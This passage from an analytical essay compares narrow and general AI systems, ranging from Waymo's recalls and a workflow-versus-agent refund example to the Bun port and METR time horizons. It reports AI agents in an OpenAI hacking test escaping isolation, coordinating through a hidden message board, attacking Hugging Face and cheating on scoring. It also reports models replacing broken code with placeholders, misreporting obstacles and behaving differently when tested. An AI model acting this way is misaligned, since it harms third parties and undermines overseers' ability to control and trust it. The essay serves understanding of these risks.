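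A different weakness appeared in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once they had gone by, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall. The software had dropped the order to stop while the officer was out of view, whereas most human drivers would assume that it still applied.

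### Repairing one failure at a time

Waymo corrected each of these problems, but several came back in a similar form:

| Problem | Waymo's correction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | New software, 5–17 November 2025 | Further violations led to a new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Driving into flood water | Tighter limits on roads and weather, from 20 April 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
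| Entering freeway construction zones | New software, 16–29 June 2026 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November |
| Ignoring a police officer's order once the officer was hidden | New software, complete by 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The school-bus inquiry covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. If so, its later improvements may have worked where the original correction did not. The Austin case also shows that a violation after the correction does not always result from a fault in the corrected software.

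The freeway evidence is worse for Waymo. Eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, four to five months after the construction-zone correction began. Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in other states too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed another recall for closed lanes, covering all 4,488 of its cars. Waymo was still working on the correction for this recall in late November.

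None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. Waymo described its two November recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology as it takes on more complex driving (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). That description has some merit, because Waymo can teach its whole fleet to respect a hidden police officer within two weeks, while a human driver who learns the same lesson does not pass it on to other drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

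The number of failures can grow even as the software improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software handles 200 kinds of situation badly and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, close to Waymo's distance in the first half of 2026, would meet 80 such situations a week. If engineers correct 20 kinds in a year while the fleet doubles in size, the rate per mile falls by 10% but the weekly total rises to 144. The Los Angeles Times found a similar pattern in Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles, which tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

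An ordinary driver who covers 13,000 miles a year would meet any one of these situations about once every 770 years, so people cannot have practised for them either. Drivers handle most of them because they know what water, road workers and police officers are, whereas a software fix may cover only the version of a problem that engineers have studied. These failures are examples of McCarthy's qualification problem, which learned perception has not removed.

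Unlike corrections, limits on the operating domain can prevent a failure whatever its cause. While Waymo keeps its cars off the freeways, none of them can enter a closed freeway lane. A limit on total orders, which Knight Capital lacked, would have had the same advantage. But a broad limit costs Waymo business, so the company has a reason to choose a narrower one. The limits of 6 November proved too narrow within three days.

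### More general driving models

Some developers think the answer is a more general driving model, such as an end-to-end model, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into the car's path without separate hand-designed stages for perception, prediction and planning. Tesla announced in 2024 that one such network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance software for city streets. Wayve, a London company, also builds end-to-end models and says its software can drive in places it has not mapped in detail.

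Their developers claim that engineers no longer have to foresee each situation, because the model learns how people handled similar ones. They expect the model to keep improving with more data and computation, which is Sutton's argument applied to driving. They also hope that a model with general knowledge from text and images will recognise things missing from its driving data, such as a mattress on the road or a handwritten detour sign.

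Waymo researchers tested part of this idea in 2024 with EMMA, an experimental system built on Google's Gemini model. They trained it to plan a path, detect objects and trace the layout of the road. Training on all three tasks together improved its results on each, the opposite of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about. But EMMA could process only a few camera frames at a time and did not use radar or lidar. It also needed a lot of computing power, which could delay its response, and a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres during each second of delay.

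Good scores on such tests can also be misleading. A common method takes a recording of human driving and measures how closely the model's planned path matches what the driver did next. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues gave a simple network the car's own recent movements and a command such as "turn left", but no camera images. On a widely used set of recordings, it did about as well as models that could detect the road. Cars mostly continue moving as they just were, so the network could score well without being able to detect obstacles. The recordings also cannot show what would happen after a model makes a mistake, because the human driver did not make it.

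Results from public roads would be more convincing, but a comparison requires both crash counts and miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available for its study. Tesla has since started a robotaxi service in Austin. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, one day after the car launched there, though an investigation is not a finding of fault.

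Waymo's recalls suggest what a more general model might improve. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which wider knowledge could help with. In the other cases, recognition was often good enough. The software detected the flood water, the school bus and the officer's signal, but the cars then did the wrong thing. A general model would also have to be better at deciding how to respond, but it copies the behaviour of human drivers, who also drive past school buses.

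A driving system built from separate stages is easier to check. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic environment whose developers used it to test the planning stage of Autoware, an open-source driving system. They gave the planner perfect information about the surrounding vehicles and traffic lights, which ruled out faulty perception as a cause of any crash. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The separate stages did not make Autoware safe, but they let the developers identify the stage at fault. A single network without such stages has no planner to test separately.

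Corrections to an end-to-end model are also harder to confirm. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus failures to a particular feature and changed its priority. With an end-to-end model, they would probably have to add examples of school buses and retrain it, which could change how the car behaves elsewhere. They would then rely more on statistics to check the new model. If human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the model has to drive about 14 million miles without one before its developer can be 95% confident that its rate is lower. A fleet of Waymo's size covers that distance in about four weeks, with passengers on board. A company with 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would need more than two and a half years, and a major change to the model during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

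Developers can combine the two designs so that a general model proposes a path and simpler software rejects it if it breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on crossing a line of cones. Engineers could test that rule separately and keep it unchanged when they retrain the model. That check would have kept a car from swerving into a closed lane to avoid another hazard, but it would not have helped in Phoenix unless the software had first recognised the signs.

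## Language-model agents and fixed workflows

A robotaxi's software can only drive, whether engineers build it as a series of stages or as a single network. A language-model agent with access to a computer can write programs, search the web, send messages and spend money. Many jobs need little of that freedom, but in May 2026 that freedom let one engineer move a large program to a new programming language in 11 days. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into another company's systems, although nobody had asked them to.

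### Who chooses the next step

*Building effective agents* (2024), from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the order of the steps, and a language model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the steps itself, usually in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The loop ends when the model finishes the task or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

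A workflow therefore runs its steps in an order set by fixed rules, but uses a learned model to produce their content. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the distinction between workflows and agents and adds that agents can recover from errors and keep working towards a goal.

Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, which may be a single call to a model. It suggests workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems that take an unpredictable number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. Anthropic earns more when customers use its models more, so its advice to start small is not obviously self-serving.

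### One refund request, handled twice

Suppose an online shop refunds faulty goods within a year of purchase and sends any refund request above £200 to a member of staff. A customer writes that the £40 kettle she bought in March has started to leak.

In a workflow, a language model first classifies a customer's message as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question. The model then extracts the order number and the complaint. Ordinary code looks up the order, checks the date and price, and pays the refund. The model drafts a reply, and the code checks that the amount in the reply matches the payment. The model never decides whether to pay, though it could still misread the complaint.

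An agent would instead receive the message, the shop's policy, and tools for searching orders, paying refunds and writing to customers. It might look up the order, ask for a photograph of the leak and then pay the refund. This customer would probably get the same result, but the agent would take longer and cost more.

Suppose another customer got her kettle as a present from her brother and has no order number. If the programmers planned for missing numbers, the workflow passes her to a member of staff. If they didn't, it may keep asking for a number she can't supply. An agent could search for the order under her brother's name and address. It would then have to decide whose card to refund and how much it may tell her about her brother's purchases. A sensible employee would ask a manager. The agent might also ask, or it might refund her card, which would let a fraudster with the same story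 collect the money for someone else's order.

The shop can reduce this risk by putting limits in the refund tool. If the tool refunds only the card used to buy the item, and never pays more than £200, the agent can't break those rules however it interprets the policy. Anthropic gives refund requests as an example of a workflow but also recommends agents for customer support, with ordinary software issuing the refunds. These recommendations are compatible because an agent can manage the conversation while fixed code controls the payments.

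### What generality made possible

The best-documented case for the general approach is a translation between programming languages. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to arrange for memory to be freed. Mistakes in doing this had caused leaks and crashes for years. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines, excluding comments, from Zig to Rust.

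Engineers usually avoid such rewrites because colleagues keep adding features to the old version during the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. Sumner thought this rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

A fixed translator would have struggled because the Zig code did not state how long each piece of memory stays in use or which part of the program should free it, and a programmer has to establish both to write the Rust version. Sumner had Claude trace this through the whole program and record its conclusions. He also spent about three hours working with Claude on a written guide to expressing common Zig patterns in Rust.

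He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One instance of the model translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the busiest times, about 64 instances together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute.

None of the code worked at first. After Sumner reorganised it, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the instances used as a task list. Once the program ran, they did the same with failed tests. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks and do not depend on Zig, so Sumner could use them on the new version. It passed all of them on six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged it on 14 May, 11 days after he began. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices,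 or roughly 31 cents a line.

About two minutes into the main run, instances that shared a copy of the code began to set aside or discard one another's unfinished work. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted every part of the program to compile, some instances replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. These compiled, but compiling was only a proxy for working code. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

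The translation passed every test, but Sumner counts 19 faults that it introduced, all since corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a check from the released version of the program, along with a necessary action inside it. The development version kept both and worked. The new version also fixes 128 faults that users can reproduce in the last Zig version.

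Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in a good result. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in July and found the Rust version of Bun inside it, so it was already running on millions of devices.

Sumner ran the port through about 50 workflows, each a loop of translating or fixing code, reviewing it and correcting it. For most of the 11 days he watched the results and had the loops changed when they went wrong, rather than leaving an agent to pursue a goal alone. The model was general enough to handle whatever each file contained, and the loops kept each piece of work small enough to check.

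### How small errors add up

An agent may need dozens of steps for one task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, then:

chance of completing n steps = sⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
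| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

In the refund example, suppose the workflow uses a model for two steps where errors matter, and the agent uses the same model to make 12 choices. If the model is right 99% of the time at each step, the workflow gets 98% of ordinary requests right and the agent gets 89%, because the model has fewer chances to make a mistake in the workflow.

The formula underestimates the chance of success if the agent can detect and undo its mistakes. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs nine out of ten of these. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. Bun's compiler and tests helped the model in this way by reporting most errors early enough to fix. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of agents' recent progress to greater reliability and a better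 ability to adapt to mistakes.

Recovery does not help with an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. It also fails if the agent can't tell that something is wrong. An agent that misreads the refund policy at the start may apply the same misreading at every later step, so its errors are no longer independent. It would also find no fault when it checked its work against that misreading. Using a separate reviewer, as Sumner did, helps only to the extent that the reviewer does not miss the same errors.

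### Time horizons

METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its researchers pay skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They give the same tasks to an agent and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate for the agent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person.

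A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the same model. A business that can't tolerate failure in half of its cases would therefore need to plan around tasks much shorter than 16 hours.

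Even an 80% success rate is low for paying refunds, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. As a rough illustration, fitting METR's type of curve to the two figures for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

These two horizons can also be used to check the compounding formula. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at least 5.2. Its success rate falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, so something other than the number of steps must affect it.

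METR found that GPT-5, an older model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it on the tasks it always fails would waste money, but a user who knew only its average success rate might expect repeated runs to solve any task eventually. A firm that found out which kinds of task the agent always completes could give it those and keep the others, in effect finding its operating domain by experiment.

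*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks, its new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the earlier margins of error. However, the estimates apply mainly to software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

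METR's definition of task length explains most of the gap between 16 hours and the Bun port, which amounted to a year's work for three engineers. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Sumner's workflows divided the port into mostly small pieces, each with a test or a reviewer, and he dealt with many of the problems that affected the whole program himself.

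### The same task eight times

A customer-service agent has to get the same request right every day, so its average score across different tasks is not enough to judge it. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra introduced τ-bench to measure this consistency. The agent uses a set of tools and a written policy to serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and the test compares the final state of the business's database with the correct one. The researchers repeat each task and count how often the agent gets it right in every attempt.

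GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, the model would have completed only 2% of the tasks all eight times. As with GPT-5 in METR's tests, the model completed some tasks reliably but not others.

Newer models do far better. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telephone-company tasks and 82% of the shop tasks in τ²-bench, a successor benchmark. These are OpenAI's own figures for average success, and models released since then may score higher. They don't measure how many tasks GPT-5.2 would get right eight times in a row. For the shop tasks, that share could be anywhere from about 20%, if the model had the same 82% chance of passing each task, to 82%, if it always passed the same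 tasks and failed the rest.

Some companies have responded by moving steps back into code. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that the business-software company Salesforce was relying more on fixed rules in its agent product, Agentforce. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, had instructed the agent to send a survey after every conversation. The agent sometimes failed to send it for no clear reason, so Vivint and Salesforce replaced the instruction with a fixed trigger.

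Salesforce kept language models in the product but changed how it divided the work. It also sells the rule-based features, so its executives' remarks about the limits of language models are partly marketing. The survey is still a good example of a step that needs no judgement. When a condition always leads to the same action, a line or two of code can handle it, and a model can't do better than that code.

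### The July 2026 incident

Forgetting a survey is a failure to do something the company asked for, whereas the agents in OpenAI's hacking test failed by doing things nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, called ExploitGym. Each agent had to find a weakness in a given piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden code. To measure what the agents could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended to keep them off the internet and, in this test, apart from one another.

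The agents got round both restrictions by using a shared internal service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Some looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety institute, examined the period from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

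Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI writes that some used riskier methods the longer they worked. The test had no fallback for a task that an agent couldn't solve.

A proxy prolonged the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had the right code, which they had obtained by cheating. But some had read in a public description of the test that the scoring also checked how an agent found the code, and they kept attacking to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include it, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

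MYCIN could not represent the danger to a cholera patient, but some of these agents recognised a limit and still did not respect it. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope", then weighed that against finding the solution. Another held back from running unauthorised code until a third agent messaged it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert from June.

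| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. | Staff on call decided that the test could continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put a shared service out of action. | Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. |
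| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. | OpenAI did not detect it. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials. | OpenAI began to stop the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. |

As at Knight Capital, people let the system keep running when they did not yet understand the fault. Rebuilding the service fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents still had a reason to look for more, and they found new ones within days.

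The number of agents also mattered. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If that agent can tell the others, they can all get out the same way. A failure rate of 0.1% is therefore far too high for a barrier that 1,200 agents are testing, although it is good for each step of a refund or a software port.

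A program that tried a fixed list of attacks on the target software would have scored worse on the test, but on the impossible tasks it would have stopped at the end of its list. Similarly, the worst KataGo could do when it met the ring attack was lose a game. The agents adapted to obstacles, as a general system should, but in doing so they went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

The setting was unusual because OpenAI had loosened the safeguards and given the agents hacking problems and a great deal of computing time. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but not how often an agent doing office work would exceed its instructions.

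### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found related problems in tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved on 28 September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October for work that needs little human help. The model sometimes carried on when it should have asked for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always describe its actions accurately.

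The usual remedy for an agent's mistakes is for a person to check its work, but inaccurate reports make this less effective. Someone who reads that an agent has tested a program may not test it themselves. Sumner did not rely on the model's account of the Bun port, because the compiler and the tests gave him independent results.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop when a task became difficult. The refund agent involves the same trade-off. To improve on the workflow, it has to keep trying in some cases where an order number is missing, but it may pay the wrong person if it never gives up. Ideally it would keep trying only with methods the shop allows, but the shop would have to list those methods in advance or trust the model to recognise them.

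In another incident shortly before the decision, on 20 September, an agent in training, based on a different model, got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. This response was much faster than in July. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

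By mid-November OpenAI had resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new version only partly settles the concerns about its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "blocker deception". According to its summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

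The card also states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. If he is right, testing on held-back cases, the standard method for narrow systems, is less informative for agents than for a credit-scoring formula, which gives the same answer in a test as in use.

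### Bounded services or general agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting broad abilities from a collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. He called this comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. One service develops new services, so the collection can keep expanding to new tasks. Drexler argued that such a collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, while people still chose the goals and decided what to do with the results.

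Drexler allowed for agents but argued that developers don't need to put every ability into one agent, because they can build and test the components separately. His proposal would keep much of what makes narrow systems easier to check, and would let people limit what each service can access, as the shop did with its refund tool.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which only supply information and leave every action to a person, would be outcompeted by agents. Gwern argued that agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for someone's approval. They also learn better, on this account, because they can choose which experiments to run or which data to collect and so get the information they need most, while a passive system is limited to what people give it. Even a company that prefers tools would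 then be under pressure to use agents, because its competitors will.

The Bun port supports Gwern's argument that waiting for approval slows a system down. No engineer can read 1,300 lines a minute, and if Sumner had insisted on approving each change, the port would have lost most of its speed. But the way he organised the work resembles Drexler's proposal. Each instance of the model had a limited job, other instances checked its work, and a person set the goal and decided whether to use the result. General systems that call narrow tools, such as a language model that consults a chess engine, also fit Drexler's scheme. Gwern's objection applies less to Drexler's bounded services than to pure tools, because a service can act on its own within its limits.

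The July incident is a more serious problem for Drexler. OpenAI had given each agent a separate, bounded task, but the agents combined into a larger system by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. OpenAI believes they learned to do this in training where agents were meant to cooperate. A collection of bounded services is safe only if something outside the models keeps them bounded, and OpenAI's barriers failed to do so. Better barriers might have worked, since the agents needed both a way to communicate and a way out. But each restriction also makes the agents less useful, so Gwern's point about competition applies again.

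Companies have so far both yielded to that pressure and resisted it. OpenAI abandoned a release and cut its models off from the internet during training, then released a new version seven weeks later while competing closely with Anthropic. Salesforce's customers took some decisions away from agents because the harm from mistakes outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Gwern's argument is strongest for work like the port, which involves too many decisions for people to approve. It is weaker for refunds, because code can settle ordinary requests at once and a member of staff can handle unusual ones the next morning, such as the request from the customer whose brother bought the kettle.
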